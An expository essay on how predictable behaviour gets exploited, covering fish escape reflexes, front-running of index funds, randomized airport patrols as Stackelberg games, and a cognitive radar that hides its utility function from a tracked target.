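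But an animal can vary its behavior without gaining anything from being hard to predict. It may have several equally good escape routes, or its body and senses may limit how accurately it can choose one. *State-dependent mortality can enhance behavioral unpredictability* (Okuyama, 2020) shows mathematically that selection can favor unpredictability even when no opponent is trying to predict the animal. In the model, unpredictable foraging makes the amount of food an animal finds more variable. If the animal's chance of dying depends on its size or fat reserves, a variable food supply can be better for it than a steady one.

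Experiments on insects give some support to the idea that being unpredictable protects prey. *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* links growing up near predators to more variable turning and better survival in adult fruit flies. In earlier work, however, flies raised with jumping spiders climbed faster and carried less fat, so variable turning may not explain the better survival.

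In *Condition dependence of (un)predictability in escape behavior of a grasshopper species*, Winter, Wirsching and Schielzeth (2023) tested whether being unpredictable takes resources that a weakened animal lacks. They weakened 66 grasshoppers by injecting them with dead bacteria and compared their escape jumps with those of 66 untreated ones. The weakened insects' jumps varied less in length, as would be expected if unpredictability takes resources, but they were also shorter, and they varied just as much relative to their average length. The direction of the jumps was no more predictable than in the untreated insects.

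### The snake that startles its prey

The tentacled snake of Southeast Asia, which eats only fish, exploits an escape response that is too predictable. Many fish react to a sudden disturbance with a *C-start*, bending into a C away from the disturbance and darting off. This reflex is extremely fast and gets the fish away from most predators.

In 2009, the biologist Kenneth Catania described how the snake exploits this reflex. The snake lies still in a bent posture until a fish swims between its head and its body. Just before it strikes, it twitches its body, sending a pressure wave through the water. The fish turns away from the body and often toward the snake's jaws. Because the twitch helps determine which way the fish flees, the snake does not have to wait to see the direction.

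Young snakes don't have to learn where to aim. *Born Knowing* reports tests of newborn snakes that had never met a fish, and *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* describes the method. A thin transparent sheet kept the snakes from touching the fish but let the pressure wave through. The snakes consistently struck where an escaping fish would be. When glass blocked the pressure wave, the fish no longer responded to it, but the snakes still struck where the head of a fleeing fish should have been.

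The snake therefore exploits the fish's policy without any experience of it. The snake's prediction evolved, and it applies to fish in general rather than to the individual fish in front of it. A fish that always turns away from a disturbance already follows a perfectly consistent rule, so the snake gives it no reason to become more coherent. The fish would do better to be less predictable, at least around tentacled snakes.

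### Robotic prey

Szopa-Comley and Ioannou tested whether random escape helps prey against a predator that can adapt. The predators were blue acaras, South American fish that chase guppies and other small prey. The prey was an artificial item carrying food, which a robot beneath the tank moved with magnets. When an acara came within 27 centimeters, the prey fled in a straight line at about 16 centimeters a second.

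Each acara had 20 trials, 540 in total. For some of the fish, the prey always fled at the same angle relative to the fish's approach, and for the others it fled at a random angle each time. If unpredictability protects prey, the fish in the random group should have taken longer to catch it.

The researchers compared capture times in the 325 trials where the fish caught the prey within ten seconds and found no effect of predictability. This comparison included only 23 fish, so the researchers could have missed a small difference, but the fish had clearly changed how they hunted.

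Prey that fled directly away took longer to catch, and acaras that had learned to expect this approached faster before the prey moved. Acaras facing prey that fled at random angles approached at an intermediate speed, regardless of which way the prey was about to flee. When the prey then fled at a sharp angle, these acaras accelerated harder than those that could anticipate the angle. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou conclude that these adjustments canceled the expected benefit of fleeing at random.

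The extra acceleration may have used more of the predators' energy, though the experiment didn't measure this. Over a long chase with many turns, the added effort might lead a predator to look for easier prey. The robot turned only once, at the start, and fled more slowly than a fish making a C-start. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou expect random escape to work better against ambush predators, which usually can't change course once they have struck.

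The predictable robot fled from the same fish at the same angle 20 times. A wild predator rarely gets so many chances at one animal, so guppies that each had a different fixed angle might be as hard to anticipate as guppies that chose their angles at random.

### When a wrong guess is expensive

Random choice raised the rats' rewards but did not delay the capture of the robotic prey. A simple inequality helps to explain the difference. Let *d* be the amount by which randomizing lowers the opponent's chance of guessing right, *c* what the agent gains when the opponent guesses wrong instead of right, and *k* the average cost of sometimes making a move that is worse for other reasons. Randomizing pays if

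*d* × *c* > *k*.

All three terms favored the rats facing competitor 3. That program would have predicted about 69 percent of the choices rats made against competitor 1, but it predicted only about 52 percent of the choices rats made against it. Each wrong prediction gave the rat a whole reward, because the program could not change its guess after the rat had moved. Going left was as easy as going right, so *k* was zero.

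For the robotic prey, *d* was large because an acara can't foresee a random angle. But *c* was close to zero because the acara could correct a wrong guess by steering. If a wrong guess delays a predator by a tenth of a second, prey moving at 16 centimeters a second gains only 1.6 centimeters. That could save a guppy next to a crevice, but it makes little difference in an open tank. The acaras also limited the effect of a wrong guess beforehand by choosing an intermediate speed that suited any angle.

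A snake that strikes at the wrong place probably loses its meal, so *c* is large for the fish it attacks. Randomizing would still be dangerous, because a fish that sometimes turned toward a disturbance would sometimes swim into an ordinary predator's mouth. *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* suggests that prey can reduce this danger by choosing among several good directions. However, the best directions depend on whether the predator can adjust its path, and a fish has very little time to find out what is attacking it.

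Whether the reflex survives depends on how often fish meet the specialist. Suppose a C-start raises a fish's chance of surviving an ordinary attack from 50 to 80 percent, but lowers its chance against a tentacled snake from 50 to 10 percent. If a fraction *s* of attacks come from snakes, the reflex helps on balance when 0.3 × (1 − *s*) > 0.4 × *s*, or when *s* is below about 43 percent. A specialist can therefore keep exploiting a predictable response as long as other predators make that response worth having, which biologists call the *rare enemy effect*.

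## Index funds whose trades are known in advance

Traders can predict what an index fund will do by reading an announcement, whereas the acaras and the programs that played against the rats first had to learn an animal's habits. A stock index, such as the S&P 500, is a list of companies with a rule for how much weight each one gets. An *index fund* offers investors the return on that list by holding shares in those companies. The fund has to buy shares in any company that joins the list and sell its shares in any company that leaves.

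In *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?*, Li studied American exchange-traded funds (ETFs). The major index companies announce changes to their indexes at least five days before they take effect, and most ETFs that follow these indexes make the whole trade at the closing price on the day of the change. Other traders can therefore *front-run* the funds by buying a company's shares before it joins the index and selling them to the funds at a higher price.

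Lee (2011), in *The Hidden Costs of Indexing*, describes what happened after Standard & Poor's announced on January 26, 2010, that Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, would join the S&P 500. Everyone then knew that index funds would buy the stock on February 12. Its price rose from $68 to around $76 in a few days, although Lee doubts that the announcement made the company more valuable.

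The usual effect is much smaller. In Li's data, which cover 122,492 additions and deletions from 2012 to 2020, the median trade was worth about $276,000. For funds that track public indexes, the price moved against the fund by an average of 0.67 percent in the five days before the fund traded, and then moved back by 0.20 percent.

Suppose a fund of this kind buys 2,760 shares at a closing price of $100. A trader who bought those shares five days earlier at $99.33 and sells them at the close makes 67 cents a share, or about $1,850 before costs. If the price then slips to $99.80, the fund's new shares are worth $552 less than it paid. The other 47 cents of the rise remains, so the fund could have avoided paying it only by buying earlier.

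### A consistent rule that costs money

The fund's preferences are consistent. If its goal is to match the index's return as closely as possible, it should trade at the close on the day of the change, because the index adds the stock at that price. Front-running lowers the index's return as much as the fund's, so the fund still appears to have done its job perfectly. Its investors bear the loss, and they would prefer a higher return.

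When a stock joins the index and later leaves, the fund can lose money through something like a money pump. It buys the stock after a rise, sells it after a fall, and ends up with the same holdings as before but less money. The cyclic trader lost money because her preferences were circular, whereas the fund followed two changes in the index. Making the fund more coherent would not help, because traders profit from knowing its policy and can work out its next trade from the announcement.

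### The yearly cost to investors

Investors' yearly loss depends on how much of its portfolio a fund replaces. The median fund in Li's study replaced 16 percent in 2020, and each replacement involves a sale and a purchase. Li estimates that funds on public indexes pay 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points) more per trade than funds whose lists are not public. The extra cost is 2 × 16% × 30 = 9.6 basis points a year, or $9.60 on a $10,000 investment. By comparison, the average ETF fee, weighted by fund size, was 15.1 basis points.

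The 30 basis points are less certain than they appear in this calculation, because they measure how much further prices moved back in the 60 days after the trade, when many other things could have affected prices. In the five days before the trade, the two kinds of fund differed by only 14 basis points. Using that difference instead would make the extra cost about 4.5 basis points a year.

Press reports of Li's research give other figures. Gordon's *ETF industry hits back at claim index rebalances kill returns* puts the average loss at 14.6 basis points a year. Baxter-Derrington's *'Poor execution strategies' cost ETFs $1.7bn in rebalancing costs* gives a total of $1.7 billion for ETFs alone, while a draft by Li puts the possible saving for all American index investing at $3.9 billion a year. Li's estimate assumes that every fund could save as much as those that already hide their trades.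 That seems optimistic, because the funds would still need to buy the same shares, and their purchases could push up prices on other days.

People in the industry told Gordon that Li had overlooked managers' methods for keeping trading costs down. The holdings data suggest that managers seldom use these methods for index additions and deletions. Apart from Vanguard's ETFs, which don't publish daily holdings, nearly all the funds completed each trade within a day, and the values they reported were consistent with trading at the close.

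More recent work also finds funds trading at the last minute. Morningstar's *The Hidden Costs of Passive Investing* describes a June 2025 paper by Iro Tasitsiomi, who argues that waiting until the end of the day lets sophisticated traders trade ahead of the funds and supply shares on unfavorable terms. Swedroe's *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication* cites measurements from 2019 to 2023. In roughly the last ten seconds before the close, stocks being added to an index rose by an average of 9 basis points relative to stocks not involved in the change. By the next morning they had fallen back by 13 basis points. At a turnover of 16 percent, overpaying by 13 basis points on every purchase would cost about 2 basis points a year. This estimate excludes sales and any price rise on the days before, so it doesn't contradict Li's larger figures.

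### Hiding the date or the list

Vanguard, a large fund company, hides when its ETFs trade. It publishes their month-end holdings 15 days late, so Li could not see the trades directly. Li instead compared 16 Vanguard ETFs, each with an ETF from its rival BlackRock that followed the same index and traded on the announced day. The returns of each pair were almost identical for most of the year, but they diverged from about five days before an index change to five days after it. This suggests that Vanguard was trading some shares early and some late.

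After adjusting for fees, Vanguard's funds gained an average of 1.8 basis points on BlackRock's around each quarterly change, or 7.3 a year. They gained nothing around comparison dates a month later. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between public and private lists, because each pair of funds had the same shares to buy and sell.

The drawback of this method is *tracking error*, the amount by which a fund's return differs from its index's return. Using BlackRock's funds as stand-ins for the indexes, Li estimated the standard deviation of this error at 10.6 basis points a year. If the yearly differences follow a bell curve, a Vanguard fund would fall behind its rival in about one year out of four, despite being ahead on average.

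Other funds hide what they will trade. About 37 percent of the ETFs followed private indexes, usually compiled by the company that runs the fund. For example, the Schwab 1000 ETF follows an index whose changes Schwab does not announce beforehand, yet its returns are more than 99 percent correlated with those of an S&P 500 fund. Such a fund can follow its own index exactly, so its deviation from a better-known index doesn't count as tracking error. But American regulators require it to publish its holdings every day, so if it spread a purchase over a week, traders would know after the first day.

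These funds are not necessarily cheaper for investors. They charged an average of 50 basis points a year, compared with 32 for funds on public indexes, and that 18-point difference is larger than Li's estimated saving of 9.6. They also tend to be smaller and newer, so secrecy may not be the reason for the higher fees.

Most managers have little reason to copy Vanguard. They earn a fixed fee whether or not they beat the index, and investors may take a high tracking error as a sign of poor management. Practitioners told Li that some managers' pay depends on how closely they match the index. A fund that accepts some tracking error in return for lower costs gives more weight to its investors' money than one that accepts none, but it can be equally coherent.

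### Announcing an order to attract the other side

Hiding a trade can also be a mistake. In *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) find that traders who announce the size of their orders in advance usually lower their own trading costs.

The first concerns private information. A dealer who buys shares from a stranger has to worry that he is selling because he knows something bad about the company, so she offers less. An index fund sells because a company has left the index. If the dealer knows that is why the fund is selling, she doesn't need to guard against a hidden reason and can offer a better price.

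The second reason is that an announcement helps buyers and sellers find each other. If a fund sells a million shares without warning, it has to accept whatever price the buyers in the market at that moment offer. If it announces the sale a week ahead, investors who were planning to buy can wait for it, and dealers can set money aside.

By contrast, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) conclude in *Predatory Trading* that when other traders know someone is forced to sell, they sell too and buy back afterwards. The price falls further than it otherwise would, and the forced seller gets less.

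### What competition changes

Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, built a model in which either result can occur. An investor must sell a known quantity in the second of three periods. Traders who know this can buy or sell in any period, but must end with the same holdings they started with. Each sale lowers the price immediately, and part of the drop may persist into the next period.

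In their main illustration the asset is worth $100, the investor sells 20 units, and each unit sold lowers the price by 5 cents. The sale reveals nothing about the asset's value. If nobody anticipates it, the investor receives $99. At the two extremes, their equations give these prices:

| Traders who anticipate the sale | Price recovers fully between periods | Price does not recover |
|---|---|---|
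| None | $99.00 | $99.00 |
| One | $99.33 | $98.67 |
| Many, competing until none makes a profit | $99.67 | $99.00 |

When prices recover fully and an investor sells 20 units, competing traders sell 6⅔ units before the investor does, buy 13⅓ from the investor, and sell another 6⅔ afterwards. The market absorbs only 6⅔ units in each period, so the price falls by 33 cents instead of a dollar. The effect of the traders' early sales has worn off by the time the investor sells, and the investor gains from their purchases.

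A lone trader buys less from the investor to keep the price low. If prices don't recover, he also sells 13⅓ units beforehand, so the investor has to sell at a price the trader has already pushed down. Bessembinder and colleagues calculate that a lone trader helps the investor as long as less than about 76 percent of the price fall persists into the next period. Competing traders help whenever any of the fall wears off. Competition limits how much each trader can profit, as it did for the dealers who sold swaps to the cyclic trader.

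### An oil fund's monthly trade

Bessembinder and colleagues tested the model on the United States Oil Fund, which follows the price of crude oil by holding futures, which are contracts to buy oil at a later date. Each month, the fund has to sell its contracts before they expire and buy ones that expire later. It lists the dates of these trades on its website, and anyone can use its published size to estimate how many contracts it will trade. On one day in February 2009, it sold about 85,000 contracts, 16 percent of that day's trading in them. A trader told the Wall Street Journal that it was very easy to profit from the fund.

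The researchers examined individual accounts' trades around 12 of these dates, from March 2008 to February 2009. An average of 1,416 accounts offered to trade in the later contract on the fund's trading days, compared with 860 on ordinary days. For the expiring contract, the average was 10,470 on the fund's trading days and 9,698 on ordinary days. The gap between buying and selling prices was slightly narrower for both contracts on the fund's trading days, despite the fund's heavy trading. Many traders sold the expiring contract beforehand and bought it back when the fund sold, as the model predicts for traders who help the fund. The researchers found little or no sign of predatory trading. In the version published in 2016, Bessembinder and colleagues conclude that traders in such markets take the other side of predictable orders "rather than exploit" them.

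The fund still paid for this service. Prices moved against it by about 25 basis points before each monthly trade. The fund replaces its whole portfolio every month, so this adds up to 3 percent a year. The study compares the fund's trading days with other days, so it can't show whether keeping the dates secret would have cost the fund more or less.

### Why stock funds may do worse

Li's matched pairs come closer to answering that question for stocks, and in those pairs the secret trades cost less. One possible reason is that competition among front-runners is incomplete. In the model, they compete until prices are the same before, during and after the trade. But the stocks in Li's study rose by 67 basis points before the funds bought and then fell by 20, which left a profit for traders who got in early. Traders in the model have no costs and don't mind risk, whereas a real trader who holds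 a stock for five days could lose far more than 67 basis points on unrelated news.

The price effects also last longer for stocks. Bessembinder and colleagues estimate that only about 1 percent of a trade's temporary effect remained after a minute in the expiring oil contract, although a third remained after three minutes in the later contract. In Li's data, most of the rise before a fund's purchase had not reversed. Some of that rise may be unrelated to front-running, but in the model, a lasting effect makes a small number of early traders dangerous.

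The exact time of a trade matters too, because an early trade does the most harm when its effect has had no time to wear off. The oil fund often uses contracts that guarantee it the day's official price and leave the trading to the other party. Everyone knows which day those parties will trade, but not which minute. Stock funds that buy at the close reveal the minute as well. They do so by choice, according to David Blitzer, who chaired the S&P index committee. Li quotes him as saying that how the funds trade is "their business not ours."

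## A patrol that announces its random schedule

An index fund that trades at the close on a known day reveals both its rule and its next move. A police force can reveal only its rule, for example by announcing that its dogs search a certain terminal on two mornings out of three, chosen at random, without saying which mornings.

Game theorists study such announcements as *leader and follower games*, or Stackelberg games. The leader makes a binding commitment, and the follower learns what it is and then does whatever is best for himself. In the standard example, one firm fixes how much it will produce before its competitor decides, and earns more than if both had decided at once. The buyer who bound herself to pay no more than one cent was also a leader, and the seller who then set his price was her follower. Her best commitment involved no chance, but in some games a leader does better by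 committing to a mixed strategy, so that the follower knows the odds of each move but not which one the leader will make.

### Playing the worse move half the time

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show how much a leader can gain from such a commitment. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
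| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns the leader one unit more than Down, whatever the follower does. If both players move at the same time, the leader plays Up, the follower foresees this and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 2.

Suppose she commits to playing Down with probability *d*. The follower averages 1 − *d* from Left and *d* from Right, so he plays Right when *d* is above one half. The leader then averages 3(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 3 − *d*, so she wants *d* to be as low as possible while still getting him to play Right. At *d* = 0.51 she gets 2.49. At exactly 0.5 he is indifferent, and she gets 2.5 if he breaks the tie in her favor. At 0.49 he plays Left and she gets only 0.51.

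An observer who judged her moves one at a time would think half of them irrational, because each time she plays Down, Up would have earned her one unit more against the same reply. But her choice of policy is coherent. Committing to Up is worth 1 to her, committing to Down 2, and committing to the even mix 2.5, so she picks the mix. Unlike a maximizer who is indifferent between heads and tails, she has a strict reason to randomize, because her odds change what the follower does.

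Part of the leader's gain comes out of the follower's payoff, which averages 0.5 against her even mix, compared with 1 when neither player could commit. If he had bound himself to Left before she announced her odds, she would have played Up and he would have kept his 1. She has exploited him, in the sense defined at the start, only if he had that option. Otherwise he has just ended up with a worse share.

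### Public odds and a secret draw

The leader gets 2.5 only if the follower has to choose before seeing the draw. If he sees it first, he plays Left whenever it is Up and Right whenever it is Down. She then gets 1 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 she would get by committing to Down. Conitzer points out that a leader whose draw is visible can never gain by randomizing, so 2 is the most she can get in this game. Bob's random choice among three rock-paper-scissors programs failed for the same reason.

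A mixture of Up and Down can be worth more than committing to either without violating the independence condition, which doesn't allow a gamble to be better than both of its prizes. The gamble between the two commitments is the visible draw, and its value of 1.5 lies between their values of 1 and 2, as the condition requires. The even mix is a separate option because its draw is hidden, so the follower replies differently.

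A real follower may see some draws and miss others. Suppose he sees the draw with probability *s* and otherwise knows only the odds. The even mix then earns the leader 2.5 − *s* on average, so it beats a plain commitment to Down only while *s* is below one half. An attacker can learn a patrol's draw from a leaked roster or from someone in the car park who watches which door the dogs go through. The draw therefore has to stay secret until it is too late for the attacker to change his plan.

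### Why the best commitment doesn't hurt

Committing to a single move, such as Rock in rock-paper-scissors, can be disastrous, but the minimax theorem guarantees that some mixed strategy is safe to announce. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extend this guarantee to games in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. They prove that, with one follower, the set of payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium is at least as good for her as the set she can get when both players move at once.

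Conitzer's intuition is that the leader can commit to the mixed strategy she uses in any equilibrium of the game in which both players move at once. Every move the follower was making with positive probability is still a best reply. If he chooses the one that is best for her, she does at least as well as before, and a different commitment may be better for her.

The result requires the follower to observe the odds correctly, believe that she will keep to them and reply in his own best interest. He also has to break ties in her favor, or she has to be able to make him do so by adjusting her odds slightly, as she did by moving from 0.50 to 0.51. If neither is possible, the result holds only for the range of payoffs she might end up with.

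Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method in 2006 for calculating the leader's best odds. It takes each possible reply in turn, finds all the odds to which it is the best reply, and picks the odds among them that earn the leader most. In the game above, Left is a best reply for the follower if *d* is at most one half, and the leader then does best with *d* = 0, which earns her 1. Right is a best reply if *d* is at least one half, and she then does best with *d* = 0.5, which earns her 2.5. The method doesn't require each of the leader's moves to be the best for her when she makes it. An ordinary equilibrium does, and an extra requirement can lower the best result but not raise it. The leader's advantage therefore comes from being free of this requirement, which her individual moves appear to violate.

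### Dogs at two terminals

A *security game* is a leader-follower game between a defender, who has too few guards for all her targets, and an attacker, who picks one target. Suppose an airport has one team of dogs and two terminals. An attack does 4 units of damage at terminal A, 2 at terminal B, and none at either if the dogs stop it. The attacker wants to do as much damage as he can.

| Where the dogs go | What the attacker knows | Where he attacks | Average damage |
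|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | The rule | B | 2.00 |
| A or B, by a fair coin | The odds | A | 2.00 |
| A on two mornings in three, otherwise B | The odds | Either | 1.33 |
| A on two mornings in three, otherwise B | Where the dogs are today | The other terminal | 2.67 |

Choosing the terminal with a fair coin makes the dogs' location as unpredictable as possible, but it does no better than leaving them at terminal A. The best odds make the two terminals equally attractive to the attacker, which means guarding the more valuable one more often. But if he finds out each morning where the dogs are, this schedule does worse than keeping them at A.

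In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) compare what each side needs to know. The defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to work out the best odds for her patrol schedule. An attacker who can observe those odds doesn't need to know her payoffs. If he can't observe them, he has to use her payoffs to work out what she will do. They consider it much harder to justify assuming that real attackers can do this.

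Korzhyk and colleagues also address the worry that attackers may not study a patrol, because watching takes effort and some officers are undercover. If any unit that can guard a group of targets can also guard any part of that group, the defender's best random schedule to commit to is also one she could use in an equilibrium where neither side observes the other. She therefore doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. Unlike the leader who plays Down, she never has to make a move that would be worse whatever the attacker did. The model of Los Angeles airport meets this condition because each unit covers one place at a time. Air marshals, who must fly out and back, may not meet it. Even in simulated games without the condition, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the best commitment was almost always also an equilibrium strategy, unless the attacker could hit several targets at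 once.

### The patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomize the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*). An attacker could have learned a fixed routine by watching for a few weeks. In the terms used earlier, this was selection by redesign, because engineers changed the policy before anyone had attacked.

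*Police behaving predictably*, an article in the police trade press, describes what officers enter into the program: the locations of checkpoints and dog searches, any security breaches or suspicious activity, and the possible targets and their relative importance. These inputs can change from hour to hour. The program usually produces a schedule in less than 90 seconds.

The program turns its inputs into a schedule by solving a Bayesian leader and follower game, in which the police aren't sure what kind of attacker they face. Each kind has its own payoffs and probability. The solver, DOBSS, looks for the odds that give the police the best average result when every kind of attacker chooses his best reply. This is much harder than solving the game with one known attacker, because the possible replies multiply. With ten targets, one kind of attacker has ten possible replies, but five kinds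 have 100,000 combinations of replies. Korzhyk and colleagues report that the known exact methods are practical only for small security games.

The program then draws a schedule from the odds, and officers can adjust or override it to fit local needs. Too many overrides could bring back the patterns the program was meant to remove. For example, if an officer always moves the dogs away from a crowded terminal on Fridays, the Friday schedule becomes predictable. *Deployed ARMOR protection* describes a feature that alerts users when their changes threaten the randomization.

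Parts of such a system are easy to evaluate. Its developers can measure how fast it runs, ask officers whether they find it usable, and calculate how well its patrol odds would work against the attacker it assumes. In the two-terminal example, that calculation would show the weighted schedule allowing a third less damage than a fair coin. But the result can't show whether real attackers have the assumed payoffs, watch the patrols or choose the best reply, because the calculation takes all of this as given.

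Several years without an attack wouldn't show much either. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 5 percent without the program and 2.5 percent with it. The probability of five years without an attack is then 77 percent if the program does nothing and 88 percent if it halves the risk. An attacker who gives up on one airport may also go to another, which would look like a success in the first airport's records. The case for the patrols therefore rests mainly on the theory and on the plausible view that a fixed routine is worse.

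### People attacking three defenses

Attackers in laboratory experiments strike often enough for researchers to measure their behavior. Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, had 304 people play hackers for 50 rounds each. Before each round, a program turned some of five computers into decoys, within a fixed budget. The screen showed how many points a participant would gain by attacking each computer if it was real and lose if it was a decoy. The participant then attacked one computer or passed. Participants earned a bonus in proportion to their points.

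About a third of the participants faced a fixed defense, which always used the same two computers as decoys, and averaged 612 points out of a possible 750. Another third faced a randomized defense, which drew its decoys from unchanging equilibrium odds, and averaged 248. The rest faced an adaptive defense, which favored computers where it had often caught the attacker but also tried ones it had seldom used, and averaged 173. The adaptive defense did better than the randomized one only after at least 20 rounds.

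The randomized defense in this experiment did better because participants didn't know its odds, whereas the leader in Conitzer's game needs her follower to know them. Anyone who knew the odds would have attacked the fourth computer every time and averaged about 447 points. Participants' ignorance saved the defense about 200 points per person. The payoffs imply that the fourth computer was a decoy in about 30 percent of rounds, so moving to another target after hitting a decoy there was a mistake, much like the students' habit of dropping a good model of the "rabbit" after one loss.

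The adaptive defense relied even more on secrecy, because it contained no randomness. Gutierrez and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees only his own results can't fully exploit it. An attacker who had its code could, because he could compute the next set of decoys from his own past attacks. The defense was also weaker against four simple learning programs, which averaged between 265 and 332 points, far more than the people did. The experiment shows that this defense was hard for people to learn, and the researchers say they weren't trying to find the best one.

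The adaptive program in the experiment learned from dozens of attacks by the same person. That suits a computer network that intruders probe every day, but a terrorist may attack an airport only once, so the experiment doesn't show that the airport should have used an adaptive defense.

### When announced odds fail

The best odds depend on what the attacker wants, and the police may be wrong about that. Suppose they believe he would gain only 1 unit from attacking terminal A and 2 from attacking terminal B, perhaps because he has a grudge against an airline at B. Their own losses are still 4 at A and 2 at B. They can send the dogs to A on slightly more than one morning in three and to B on the rest. If they are right about him, he will attack B, where the dogs are nearly two times out of three, and the average damage falls to about 0.67. If he instead wants to do the most damage, he will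 attack A, and the average rises to about 2.67.

The earlier schedule, with the dogs at A on two mornings out of three, limits the average damage to 1.33 whatever the attacker wants. Tailoring the schedule to his preferences can therefore halve the loss, but a mistake about them can double it. The attacker may even cause that mistake on purpose. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a poacher who acts as if he had different payoffs.

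Having several followers causes a different problem. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, partly because followers may care more about each other than about the leader. For example, suppose two friends want to have lunch together at either of two cafés, and a reporter wants to catch them there. The friends don't mind whether she does. In any equilibrium where all three choose at once and the friends are sure to meet, she goes to the same café, because otherwise she would do better to switch. If she has to announce a café first, the friends can meet at the other one. She can't draw them back by adjusting her odds, since each friend strictly prefers to go where the other is going. At most, she can guarantee catching them half the time they meet, by announcing a coin toss.

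Finally, the follower has to believe the leader. In the game with Up and Down, Conitzer notes that she can't persuade him just by saying she will play Down. Whatever he does, she would gain one unit by playing Up instead, so he ignores her and plays Left. A promise to toss a coin is even harder to check, because no single move can show that she broke it. If she plays Up 60 percent of the time instead of 50 and he keeps playing Right, she averages 2.6 per round instead of 2.5. As in matching pennies, it takes about a hundred rounds to distinguish a bias of that size from luck. But she risks losing much more than the tenth of a unit she gains, because if he stops trusting her and returns to Left, she can get at most 1 per round.

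Trust in the announcement matters less at the airport. Korzhyk and colleagues' result means that an attacker who distrusted the announcement could work out for himself what the police should do and arrive at the same odds, provided he knew how much they valued each terminal.

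## A radar and a game player that disguise what they want

To set good patrol odds, the police have to know what an attacker wants, and they may have to infer it from what he does. Economists have an exact method for inferring what people want from what they buy, and engineers have adapted it to infer a military radar's goal. An attacker or a radar can change its behavior to mislead anyone trying to infer its goals.

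### Rebuilding a utility function from purchases

Suppose Carla and Dan each spend $12 a day on packets of tea and coffee. On Monday tea costs $1 and coffee costs $2. On Tuesday tea costs $2 and coffee costs $1.

| | Monday's basket | Tuesday's basket | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6 tea, 3 coffee | 3 tea, 6 coffee | $15 on both days |
| Dan | 2 tea, 5 coffee | 5 tea, 2 coffee | $9 on both days |

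On each day, Dan could have bought the other day's basket and had $3 left for more packets. His choices therefore violate GARP, the condition that Echenique and colleagues used to find preference cycles in supermarket records. Carla's choices satisfy it, because on each day she couldn't have afforded the other day's basket.

No utility function that increases with every good can fit choices that violate GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse also holds. If a finite list of choices satisfies GARP, some such function fits all of them, and an observer can construct it. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the theorem. A fitting function exists if and only if the observer can find a score φ for each basket and a positive weight λ for each day such that, for every pair of days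 *k* and *s*,

φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ × (cost of basket *s* on day *k* − cost of basket *k* on day *k*).

The bracket is how much more the shopper would have had to spend on day *k* to get the other basket. The other basket can score higher than the one she bought only if it cost more. The weight converts dollars into points. For Carla the bracket is $3 on both days, so with weights of 1 the two scores can differ by up to 3 points in either direction. For Dan it is −$3 on both days, so each of his baskets would have to score lower than the other.

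The scores and weights also give the observer a function that ranks baskets the shopper never bought. The value of any basket is the lowest number, over all days *k*, of

φₖ + λₖ × (cost of that basket on day *k* − cost of basket *k* on day *k*).

If both of Carla's baskets score 12 and both weights are 1, this is the smaller of *tea* + 2 × *coffee* and 2 × *tea* + *coffee*. On Monday she spends *tea* + 2 × *coffee*, so no basket she can afford scores more than 12, and hers scores 12. The same holds on Tuesday, when she spends 2 × *tea* + *coffee*.

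Other functions also fit. Carla would have bought the same baskets if her utility were *tea* × *coffee*, and the observer can't tell from two days of shopping which function is hers. The observer can still make useful predictions. Suppose both drinks cost $1 a packet on Wednesday and Carla spends $10. If she bought eight packets of tea and two of coffee, she would be choosing a basket she could have bought on Monday but passed over, when Monday's basket would cost only $9. That would violate GARP, so the observer can infer that she will buy more than two and fewer than eight packets of each.

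### A radar with a budget

A *cognitive radar* adapts its signals to whatever it is tracking. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?*, model such a radar as a shopper with a utility function. The hostile target, which could be a drone, observes the radar. If the target can work out the utility function, it can predict the radar's responses and jam it more effectively.

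The target's position and velocity change partly at random, and the radar measures them with some error. In round *k* the target chooses how erratically to maneuver, which the model describes by a list of numbers αₖ, one for each component of the motion. The radar chooses how precisely to measure each component, which gives a list βₖ. (In the mathematics, αₖ contains the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the target's random motion, and βₖ contains those of the inverse covariance matrix of the measurement errors.) The radar then solves

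maximize *u*(β) subject to αₖ · β ≤ 1,

where αₖ · β means multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results. The target's maneuvers play the part of prices and the radar's precision plays the part of packets bought. Krishnamurthy explains why precision has a cost: measuring one target more precisely makes the radar easier to detect or leaves it with worse measurements of other targets.

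The target knows its own maneuvers and observes the radar's responses, so it can apply Afriat's theorem, with its maneuvers in the role of prices. It is also better placed than someone studying supermarket records, who cannot set the prices, because it chooses its own maneuvers.

### Barely passing the test

Carla's true utility function passes Afriat's test with room to spare, since each basket would have cost $3 too much on the other day. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry call this room the *margin*. A function with a large margin lies well inside the set of functions that fit the data. An observer who has to choose one function from the set will often pick one near the middle, so a large margin makes the true function more likely to be discovered.

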